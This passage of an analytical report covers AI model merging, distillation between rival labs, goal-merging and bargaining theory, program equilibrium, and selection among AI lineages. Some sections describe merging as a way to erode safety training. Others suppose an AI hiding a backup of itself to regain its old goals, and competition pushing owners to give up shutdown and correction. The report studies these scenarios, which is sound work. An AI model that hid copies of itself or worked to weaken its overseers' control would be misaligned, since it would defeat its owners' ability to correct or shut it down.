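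These experiments mostly used specialists chosen or trained to complement each other. A competitor that wanted to pool the work of many independent developers would find models that were less well matched. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve publicly available versions of each of four base models and gave every merged model 16 standard tests. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C are newer methods that reshape the combined changes to reduce interference.

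| Versions merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 | −1.75 | −1.23 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.17 | −2.00 | −2.70 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest method, did best. Hitit and colleagues suspect the newer methods did worse because they moved the weights much further from the base. The individual versions averaged 1.11 points below their base models, while combining twelve of them produced a gain of about one point, which is small for the work of twelve developers. On this evidence, merging can collect skills within a lineage with little compute, but it is unlikely to give the lineage a sudden lead over its rivals.

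### What merging does to safety training

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. Merging seems to preserve this behaviour when all the parent models have had this training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested models made by merging two specialised versions of the same safety-trained base. The merged models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests.

Merging can weaken safety training that only one parent has. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending each of two models with its own base version, which had not received the later training. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell to around the base models' level as the share of base weights increased, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that this creates no new risk because the base models are already public. This argument is only partly convincing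 because a blend might follow harmful instructions more competently than the base model, despite having lost much of the safety training.

Two safety measures can also conflict when models are merged. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to recognise harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. In the merged model, the refusal training overwrote the ability to recognise harm. A developer therefore has to test a merged model even if both parents passed their own safety tests. A competitor in a hurry might skip this step, especially since merging requires no further training.

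### Breeding merged models in competition

Choosing which models to merge, and in what proportions, takes a lot of trial and error. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) of the Japanese company Sakana AI automated this search in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* by making merged models compete for places in a small population.

One program for merging models picks a parent with a high score and a second parent that does well where the first does badly. It chooses a random point in the list of weights and mixes the parents' weights in one proportion before that point and in the reverse proportion after it. The new model joins the population if it outperforms the worst member.

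The program also rewards unusual skills. Each test question is worth a fixed number of points, which the models that answer it correctly share. If ten models solve a one-point problem, each gets a tenth of a point, but if only one model solves it, that model gets the whole point. This keeps a specialist in the population even if its average score is low, so its skill remains available for later merges.

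Abrantes and colleagues tested their merging method on two models descended from Llama 2. One solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics test but scored zero on a web shopping test. The other scored 6% in mathematics and 89% in shopping. After 1,000 evaluations, the best merged model scored 87% in shopping, nearly as high as the second model, but only 40% in mathematics, about half the first model's score. An ordinary evolutionary method, without shared points or matching of parents, reached 32% in mathematics and 88% in shopping.

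The researchers suggest that models evolving together would face pressure to stay compatible. A lineage that drifted too far from the others could no longer produce useful offspring with them, so it would stop improving and eventually die out. Groups of models that could merge only with each other would then resemble biological species. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it leaves out that an isolated lineage's owner can still improve it by training it further or distilling skills from other models.

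### Taking a rival's skills without its consent

Merging weights requires access to them. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and merge it with its published relatives, but a closed model can be merged with a rival's only if its owner agrees or someone steals the weights. Even then, the two rivals' models would probably be too different to average. The rivals might instead agree to merge their goals, which doesn't require compatible weights. A developer can also use distillation to gain a rival's skills without an agreement.

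Distillation needs only the answers that the teacher model gives to customers. A developer writes questions in areas where its own model is weak, collects a rival model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains on the rest. A billion tokens of English text take up about four gigabytes, less than 0.3% of the size of K3's weights. If the rival charges $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $25,000. The developer still needs hardware for training, but it saves much of the work of finding out which answers and methods are good.

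In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

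The agencies say the companies got around access restrictions by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, spreading requests over several cloud providers, and using resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. If one route was blocked, software switched to another. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but say these campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use and were the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

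China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

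There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) draws on more than 300 documents, including academic papers, patents and recruitment notices, which show Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal.

The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, is harder to judge because the advisory gives little of the evidence for it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because it dates R1's release to early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

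Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models. This differs from distilling a model when the company selling its answers forbids this in its terms, because a company that publishes its weights has chosen to let others build on them.

Distillation makes a lead harder to keep. A developer can spend heavily to teach its model a new skill, and rivals can begin copying that skill as soon as customers can use it. Reuters points out that this could undercut US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, since Chinese developers can draw on work that American companies did with those chips. But they still need chips to train and run the student model. Rivals also can't distill a model that its developer keeps for internal use, so a leader could protect its best system by not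 selling access to it, though it would lose the income.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make a student model trained on them worse, but they could also harm honest customers. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. The company would give altered answers to 90 distiller accounts and 999 honest ones.

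## Merging goals: when rivals would combine instead of fighting

Two rivals whose weights are too different to combine could still agree on the goals of a single successor. They would have to negotiate those goals, build the new system together and hand over everything they own to it. Even if they could average their weights, the resulting model wouldn't necessarily have the average of their goals.

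### One successor with two goals

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AI systems with cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but a larger company spends more on supervising people whose interests differ from its own. Dai suggested that AI systems could merge without this ongoing supervision by building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals. They would need to check the new system's goals only once, while building it.

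The successor would maximise

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two systems' utility functions, which give each outcome a higher number the more a system prefers it. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

Beren Millidge said in his San Diego talk that a mind that doesn't care about paperclips wouldn't join one that does. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that it might. For example, a large system that wants only paperclips could merge with a small one that has 1% of its bargaining power and wants only staples. The merged system would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both original systems could gain.

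Whether the staple system gains depends on more than its weight. Suppose the successor can turn each unit of material into one paperclip or one staple. If both original systems valued every extra item as much as the last, each paperclip would add 0.99 to the sum and each staple 0.01, so the successor would make only paperclips. It would make some of both only if each extra item were worth less than the last.

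| How value grows with the number of items | Share of material used for staples if their weight is 1% | If their weight is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0% | 0% |
| With the square root | 0.01% | 31% |
| With the logarithm | 1% | 40% |

The parties therefore need to work out what the successor would actually do, and not just agree on the weights.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two systems that a simple weighted sum of their goals can't satisfy. One succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, the other only if at least 60% becomes staples. With equal weights, the successor would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If the chances were 90% for paperclips and 89% for staples, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple system would refuse to merge.

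Both systems might accept a coin toss, which would give them chances of 45% and 44.5%. But under standard decision theory, a coin toss is never better than both of its possible results, so the successor would have no reason to toss the coin. Dai concluded that two rational systems might agree to merge only if the resulting system was irrational by the standard theory. They could avoid this by tossing the coin to decide the weights, as long as the loser couldn't back out.

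### Partners who disagree about the facts

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that if the parties agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

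Rivals often disagree about what will happen, and fixed weights on their goals can then leave both worse off. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, while Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one.

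If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer this policy because each expects to win the bet. Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights can't match it. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

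Critch shows that, in general, a Pareto-optimal successor must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift its priorities according to whose predictions prove right. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the successor observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a red cake a 90% chance while Bob gave it 10%. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 90% and 10% after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores only 20.

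These shifts in weight accumulate with each observation. Suppose two AI systems merge with equal weights, and the first had given a probability of 60% to each of the next ten observations while the second had given 50%. After those ten observations, the first system's weight rises to 86%. A system that predicts badly could lose nearly all its influence over the successor, even though it agreed to the terms because it expected to gain.

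Critch's rule also solves a problem that Dai had raised about merging beliefs. Two AI systems find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each could instead spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Separately, each would try its own guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, so trying one would be worth only 1.35 and it would leave the safe alone. A successor that followed Critch's rule could try both guesses and favour whichever system was right, so each system would again expect 2.7.

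Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she would do better to learn what he knows than to bet against him. She might accept a lower weight in exchange for the information.

### What fighting wastes

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins 70% of the time, and fighting destroys 20 of the prize whoever wins. A can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 and B can expect 0.3 × 80 = 24. Any division that gives A between 56 and 76 is better for both than fighting. For example, if A takes 66 and B takes 34, each gains 10.

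The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point for a theory of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such a range of bargains exists under quite weak assumptions: war is costly, the parties can divide the prize freely, and neither likes to gamble for its own sake. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a bargain they both preferred, not only that each expected to gain from fighting. Fearon considers three reasons why they might fail to agree.

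One reason is hidden information. Suppose B has a secret weapon and puts its own chance of winning at 60%, while A still puts its own chance at 70%. A expects 56 from war and B expects 48. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 satisfies both. B could tell A about the weapon, but A might then find a defence against it. A also has reason to doubt the claim, because B would gain from making it even if it were false.

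Something like this may have happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army, possibly because the army hid its strength. Britain, Japan's ally, was better informed.

Another reason is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping its promises, like the rising rival in the earlier example. The bargain itself can shift the balance of power. Suppose A and B agree on 66 and 34, but A uses its larger share to buy hardware that raises its chance of winning a war to 85%. A could then expect 68 from fighting and B only 12, so A could demand as much as 88. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 24. Fearon traces preventive wars, pre-emptive wars and some wars over strategic territory to this problem. The same problem explains why two systems might keep guarding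 against each other even though both could save money by stopping.

The last reason is that the prize may be impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, and two princes can't share a throne. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but finds it the least convincing of the three reasons. The loser can usually take money or a concession on some other issue. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia bosses did to share out construction contracts. When drawing lots fails, it is usually because the loser can't credibly promise to accept the result, which is again a problem of promises.

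*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasons to states that compete to develop AI. It agrees that indivisible prizes matter least, and argues that hidden information and especially unreliable promises create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that bargaining between AI systems could still fail catastrophically even if each system served its owners faithfully.

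### Which causes of war a merger removes

A completed merger removes the risk that one side will later break the bargain. If A and B have both handed over all their assets and shut down, A can't use its larger share to demand more, because there is no longer a separate A. The successor doesn't have to trust anyone to keep the bargain, provided its own goals stay the same.

Merging also solves the problem of indivisible prizes, because the successor owns the whole prize and decides how to use it. If the original systems agreed on a lottery, the successor can carry it out, and no losing system remains to reject the result.

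Hidden information is a harder problem, because the parties must agree on terms before they merge. If A and B both overestimate their chances in a war, they may both demand too much weight in the successor, just as they would demand too much of the prize. They could agree that the successor will inspect both sides' assets after the handover and set the weights accordingly. B could then keep its weapon secret until A could no longer exploit the knowledge, and a bluff would gain nothing. But the successor would still have to estimate who would have won a war, and it would struggle to measure how much each side had been willing to lose.

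### Agreeing on the weights

Even if A and B agree about everything that would happen in a war, they still have to divide the 20 they save by avoiding it. An equal division gives A 66 and B 34. B could instead insist on 43, because A would rather accept 57 than fight for an expected 56. A could make the same kind of demand. If both are stubborn, they may fail to merge, even though they know this would leave both worse off.

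Pareto-optimality isn't enough to make a merger acceptable to both sides because, as Critch points out, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. An acceptable merger has to give each side at least what it could get without one, here 56 for A and 24 for B, and each side has a reason to exaggerate that figure.

The parties also have to agree on a common scale for their utilities. If the staple system multiplied all its reported utilities by ten, its own choices wouldn't change, but the successor would count staples ten times as heavily. Critch adds that parties might misreport their beliefs to make the successor's decisions appear to affect them more than they do.

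Bluffing can become an arms race if the parties strengthen themselves before they negotiate. Suppose either side can spend 5 on weapons to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that they will divide the savings from peace equally. If only A arms, its expected gain from war rises to 64 and B's falls to 16, so the merger gives A 74 instead of 66, a gain of 8 for the 5 it spent. B then has the same reason to arm, and if it does, the terms return to 66 and 34. After paying for weapons, A has 61 and B has 29. Together they have wasted 10, half of what a war would have destroyed.

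### Checking the successor's goals

A party to a merger gives up everything, so it needs to be confident that the successor will honour the deal. Suppose the other side may have secretly rigged the successor to serve only that side's goals. B can expect 24 from fighting, 34 from an honest merger and nothing from a rigged one, so it should agree only if it thinks the successor is at least 71% likely to be honest. A, the stronger party, can expect 56 from fighting and 66 from an honest merger. Because it has more to lose, it needs stronger evidence, enough to be at least 85% sure.

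Dai argued that checking a new system is much easier than checking an existing one. If system B shows system A some code and says it is its own, A can't easily tell whether B runs on it. But if the two build a successor in a place that both can watch, each can inspect every part. They could then transfer their assets to it in small stages and shut down at the end.

Merging goals works well for a program whose goal is a line of code. A trained model's goals are spread over billions of weights, and developers can't yet reliably read them. Two companies could agree on the training data, watch the training together and still not know what the resulting model would do with real power. They might get a successor that pursued neither side's goals, even if neither had cheated.

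Some critics of the proposal doubted that advanced AI systems would have explicit utility functions. Dai replied that systems without them could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values. This answers the objection that two systems need explicit utility functions to combine their goals, but it doesn't help them check that the successor has the agreed values.

Dai also considered systems that keep their separate bodies but modify themselves to share one goal. A trusted third party could check that every system had really made the change. This might unite many systems into a few large groups, but the merging could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

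Human control creates another obstacle to merging, as Dai later pointed out. If a company can shut down or correct its AI system at any time, a rival system would be reluctant to hand its assets to a successor that the company could switch off. If the company gives up that power to make the merger possible, it can no longer correct the successor's mistakes. If systems that could merge freely gained enough by it, competition could pressure owners to loosen their control.

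### A hidden backup of the old self

An AI system that merges with a rival can keep a complete copy of itself outside the deal, which a company usually can't do. Before the merger, the system could hide a backup and arrange for someone to run it later. The restored copy would have the system's old goals and none of the merged system's obligations, and it could try to take back what the original had given up.

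B can't rule this out by searching A's computers, since failing to find a backup doesn't prove that none exists. Asking A isn't reliable either. Even if the successor receives all of A's memories, they might not show where the backup is, because A could have had a person or another system hide it without telling A the location.

As with a defeated rival's backups, controlling the hardware that could run a copy matters more than finding every copy. The two systems can control that hardware only if together they own nearly all of it.

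A restored copy of A would still be weaker than the original, because the successor would own A's former assets and might know A's methods and weaknesses from A's memories. These disadvantages would discourage the copy from attacking alone, but not necessarily from attacking with outside help.

Critch's rule may make it more tempting to restore an old version of A. If A's predictions turn out badly, its weight in the successor falls, perhaps close to zero. A backup made before the merger would have no record of those failed predictions, and its goals would favor returning to A's original share. An owner who preferred A's goals might also want that share restored.

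Current models would have difficulty offering a merger that leaves no copies of the originals, because others hold their backups. A deal that required Anthropic to destroy a released model would conflict with its promise to keep the weights, and Moonshot can't recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded.

The parties could also keep backups openly, as insurance against a faulty successor. A third party might hold both backups and restore them if the successor broke the agreement. But this would bring back the problem of promises, because each side would again have a separate self with a reason to claim that the successor had failed, and the third party would have to judge the claim.

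### Programs that read each other's code

Rivals may be able to get much of the benefit of a merger while remaining separate. If the players in a prisoner's dilemma are programs, each could read the other's code before choosing and base its choice on that code.

The simplest version cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two such programs cooperate even if they play only once, and neither can gain by switching to a different program. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program's code, which doesn't change what it does, is enough to make the other defect. Two AI systems that relied on this method could stop cooperating whenever either received an update.

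In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program, FairBot, that can cooperate with programs unlike itself. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

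The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. If they simulated each other, they would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. Searching for proofs avoids this because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot will find that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate too. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic.

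FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect without risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which adds a second condition for cooperating: it must prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the three programs would score as follows.

| Opponent | Exact-match program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
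|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same program, written differently | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No program does best against every opponent. A rival could write one that cooperates with everyone except PrudentBot, for example.

The 2016 paper later extended the result to programs with limited computing power, which real systems would have. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again and presents two FairBots as a stable pair, meaning that neither player can gain by choosing a different program.

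Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and the search for proofs might take impossibly long. Both problems are worse for trained models, because nobody knows how to prove what trillions of weights will do in a negotiation, and showing the weights to a rival would let the rival copy the model.

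Two AI systems might each write a short program to negotiate for them. A secure computer could run both programs and reveal only their decision. The systems would still need some way to bind themselves to the result. If system A's program agrees to share a server that A controls, A can still refuse to share it.

Reading each other's code also doesn't settle how to divide the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can recognise mutual cooperation as the obvious agreement. But in the war example, A prefers 75 to 66 and B prefers 43 to 34, and both programs could be perfectly honest and still not agree on a number. Barasz and colleagues list bargaining as an open problem and expect it to be harder with three agents, where any two can agree on a division that leaves the third with nothing.

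### Inspectors from both sides

Shulman proposed joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, which would also leave the rivals separate. Such teams are one answer to Dai's problem of who could be the third party when only two groups are left, because a joint team doesn't need to be neutral if each side trusts its own members.

Such a team could also reduce the problem of hidden information. Suppose B says it has 10,000 servers in a secret location. The inspectors could visit, count them and publish only the word "confirmed". Resetting the inspectors afterwards would keep the location secret, so B could prove its strength without making itself easier to attack.

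Inspection alone doesn't enforce a treaty. If A breaks the agreement, B needs enough time and power to respond, so a warning is of little use if A can win within an hour. The inspectors also have to reach the right places, and a secret data centre is as much a problem for them as a hidden backup is for a merger. Their reports could also be wrong if one side has found a way to deceive its rival's copies.

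Inspection is still safer for rivals that can't verify a successor's goals. A failed inspection may leave each side with its own hardware and some ability to defend itself, while a rigged merger leaves the cheated side with nothing. However, inspection requires both sides to keep maintaining inspectors and defences. Shulman expected that teams of inspectors could eventually bind many groups into a singleton while the groups remained distinct. Repeated mergers could also produce one dominant agent, since each merger makes the successor larger and harder to refuse.

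### Families and firms

People already combine their interests to some extent. Someone who values a dollar for their partner as much as 50 cents for themselves would give up $40 so that the partner could have $100. A couple who both feel this way act partly on a weighted sum of their interests, though neither has calculated the weights. Business partners do something similar when they pool their money and agree on how to split the profits. Noble families often used marriage to join their fortunes and avoid damaging conflicts, and a child of the marriage could inherit from both.

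Critics of the merger proposal have argued that AI systems would differ from people only in degree. Dai replied that parents usually hand over their property as late as possible, whereas merging AI systems would transfer theirs as soon as the successor was ready. People also have other reasons for having children. Even in a close marriage, each partner keeps separate memories and some private interests, and no one can inspect either partner's mind to check what they want.

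The comparison with families and firms is still useful because most of their arrangements cover only some of their assets. Two companies can create a joint venture for one product and compete in everything else. AI systems could likewise give a jointly built system control of one data centre or one market and keep the rest of their assets. Each would lose less if the joint system turned out badly, and could transfer more if it worked well. But they would still have to guard the assets they kept, and could fight over them.

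## How copying, restoring and merging alter natural selection

AI systems that win hardware or customers become more common, so competition can gradually change which kinds of system exist. This is natural selection if the systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, unequal success and inheritance. Copying makes inheritance almost perfect, restoring a backup makes failure reversible, and merging gives a system more than one parent.

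### Copying: selection through hardware

Suppose two lineages share 10,000 servers and nobody can add more. Lineage A starts with 100 servers, or 1%, and lineage B has the rest. In each step, which might be a week or a month, A grows 5% faster than B because customers pay slightly more for its work. The ratio of A's servers to B's starts at 1/99 and rises by 5% per step. A has half of the servers when 1.05^t = 99, so

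t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 steps

| Steps | A's share of the servers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 47 | 9% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 141 | 91% |
| 188 | 99% |

A gains about five servers in the first step, but about 120 in the step after it reaches half, because selection works fastest when both variants are common.

Lineage A can replace lineage B without anyone deleting B's weights, which stay in storage the whole time. As B's instances finish their tasks, the owners of the servers start instances of A in their place. In an animal population that has reached its maximum size, by contrast, one variant can spread only as others die.

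The size of the advantage matters much more than how rare the better lineage is at first. If A started with one millionth of the hardware instead of a hundredth, it would take 283 steps to reach half, only three times as long. If its advantage were 1% instead of 5%, it would take 462 steps even from a 1% share. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version: when the better lineage is very rare, the expected wait is proportional to the logarithm of 1/share, divided by the growth advantage. If the share is zero, the wait never ends, because selection can only spread a variant that already exists.

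Copying an AI model normally doesn't create a new variant. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, count most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they multiply without mutating. For organisms such as animals and plants, they cite a rate of at most about one copying error per ten billion DNA letters per generation. If software copied Kimi K3 with that accuracy, treating each weight as one letter, a copy could have up to 280 wrong weights. In practice, software checks the copied file against the original and resends any damaged part, so a copy normally has none. New variants of a model come almost entirely from deliberate work such as retraining.

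### Restoring: extinction that can be undone

A variant that has lost all its hardware can return if someone kept a backup and wants to run it, as GPT-4o did within days of its first removal from ChatGPT. This changes the long-term effects of selection, because an improved version does not necessarily replace its ancestor permanently.

The benefit is clearest for a problem that the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964. When organisms reproduce without sex, each offspring inherits all of its parent's harmful mutations and sometimes gains new ones. The members of a population with the fewest harmful mutations may, by chance, leave no offspring. Every remaining member then has at least one more harmful mutation than they did, and only a rare mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one can repair the damage. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet because it turns in one direction.

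Suppose a population has N = 10,000 members, each offspring has on average U = 0.1 new harmful mutations, and each mutation lowers reproduction by s = 2%. A standard formula gives the expected number of members with no harmful mutations as N × e^(−U/s), which is 10,000 × e^(−5), or about 67. If the mutation rate doubles, the expected number falls to 0.45. A group that small disappears almost immediately, and its loss is one turn of the ratchet.

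Copying a model's files exactly doesn't add faults, but retraining the model can. Suppose a developer updates a model twenty times, and each update has a 10% chance of damaging some skill without anyone noticing. The final version has two such faults on average and a 12% chance of having none. A developer that kept every version can return to the last one without a fault and continue from there. But it first has to notice the fault, and it loses any useful changes made after that version unless it can repeat them or merge them back in.

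The nearest biological case is an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where it multiplies a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample. They can later thaw the ancestor, mix it with its descendants and count how many of each are present after a day of growth. They tell the two apart by a harmless genetic marker that makes colonies red or white. By generation 20,000, the descendants grew about 70% faster than the ancestor.

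The frozen samples also showed that returning to an earlier version doesn't guarantee the same improvements a second time. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was in the liquid all along but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then revived earlier members of that population and let them evolve again. Some of the later samples regained the ability, but the ancestor and the samples from the first 15,000 generations never developed it, apparently because the population first needed other mutations that did little by themselves. A developer that goes back to an old model might similarly find that the same training doesn't reproduce a skill that a later version had.

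In Lenski's experiment, variants that died out in a flask never returned to it, because thawed bacteria competed only in separate tests. Backups of AI systems will affect selection only if their owners return old variants to the main competition, and some developers already do this in research. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes one example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves programs for writing software. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on programming tasks. An early program can therefore be the basis for new versions long after later programs have outperformed it.

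An archive is most useful when conditions change. A model that lost because customers wanted speed could win if they later wanted accuracy, and its owner wouldn't have to develop it again. Some plants get a similar benefit from seeds that survive in the soil for decades.

### Merging: blending or choosing

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a serious objection to Darwin's theory. Many people then thought that offspring were a blend of their parents, like mixed paint. If so, an individual with a rare advantage would usually mate with an ordinary one, and the advantage would halve in every generation until it was too small to matter.

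The same problem would affect AI systems if every new model were the plain average of two randomly chosen parents. Suppose a skill varies among the parents with variance V, the usual measure of spread. For two unrelated parents with scores X and Y, the variance among the offspring is

Var((X + Y)/2) = (V + V)/4 = V/2

If V starts at 256, scores typically differ from the average by about 16 points. V falls to 128 after one generation and to 1 after eight, when scores typically differ from the average by only one point. The average score hasn't changed, but selection has almost no variation left to act on.

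Animals and plants avoid this because genes don't blend. A child either inherits a particular gene from a parent or doesn't, so the gene can reappear at full strength in a grandchild. Merging AI systems can work similarly if it keeps useful parts whole and drops the rest. Sakana's breeding program comes close to this because it keeps only the more successful offspring.

Selective merging can speed up adaptation because improvements in separate lineages no longer have to compete. Suppose two lineages each have 1% of the hardware, and each has a different useful change that gives it a 5% growth advantage. Without merging, as in bacteria that never exchange genes, one lineage would have to displace the other, and the second change would have to appear again in the winner. If that happened only when the winner had reached 99%, the winner would take 188 steps to get there, and the version with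 both changes would take another 94 to grow from 1% to half of the hardware, for a total of 282. A merged version that had both changes from the start would have an advantage of about 10% and would grow from 1% to half in 47 steps.

Real merges fall between blending and clean selection. Sakana's best merged model, for example, kept almost all of one parent's skill but lost about half of the other's.

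### Whether tangled lineages weaken selection

Merging and distillation make it hard to draw a family tree of AI models. A model may have one company's weights, skills distilled from a second company's model and a third company's published training method. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements this freely, "the algorithm of natural selection loses traction". In the clearest biological cases, each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents, and successful families grow at the expense of others. But if a failing family of AI models can adopt a successful family's traits, it doesn't need to shrink.

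In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution themselves. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises why they expect this to be fast. AI systems can pass on what they have learned, while living things mostly have to wait for random mutations. AI systems can also exchange adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can plug into a model to change its behaviour. Müller and colleagues compare this exchange to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from other species.

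Lo and Zhao's model suggests that each side is right about something different. In the model, conditions change and an old behaviour becomes less successful. One lineage already has the best new behaviour, while the other still has the old one but can learn and pass on what it learns. In each generation, the learning lineage closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one.

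Suppose that fraction is 20% and the better lineage starts with 1% of the population and a 5% growth advantage. After ten generations, only 11% of the gap remains. Near the best behaviour, the rival's disadvantage shrinks with the square of the gap, so the better lineage's advantage has fallen to about 0.06%. Its share levels off at roughly 1.1%, whereas it would have reached half the population in 94 generations if its rival had learned nothing. The population adapts much faster than it would through selection alone, but almost none of the change comes from one lineage displacing another.

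Which process matters more therefore depends on how freely rivals can learn from each other. If companies publish their methods and distill each other's models, the gap closes quickly and market shares may hardly move. Differences in growth have time to add up when a leader keeps its best system private, because others then learn little from it.

Some of the selection may also move inside the developers. In another version of Lo and Zhao's model, an AI agent generates several variants of itself each generation, and an outside evaluator picks the best for further learning. In the most favourable case, the gain from this search is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, where n is the number of variants. Ten variants give 2.9 times the gain of one, and a hundred give 5.2 times. The rejected variants may never reach a customer, in which case someone watching only the market would see one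 lineage steadily improving and miss the selection behind it.

### How Darwinian present AI is

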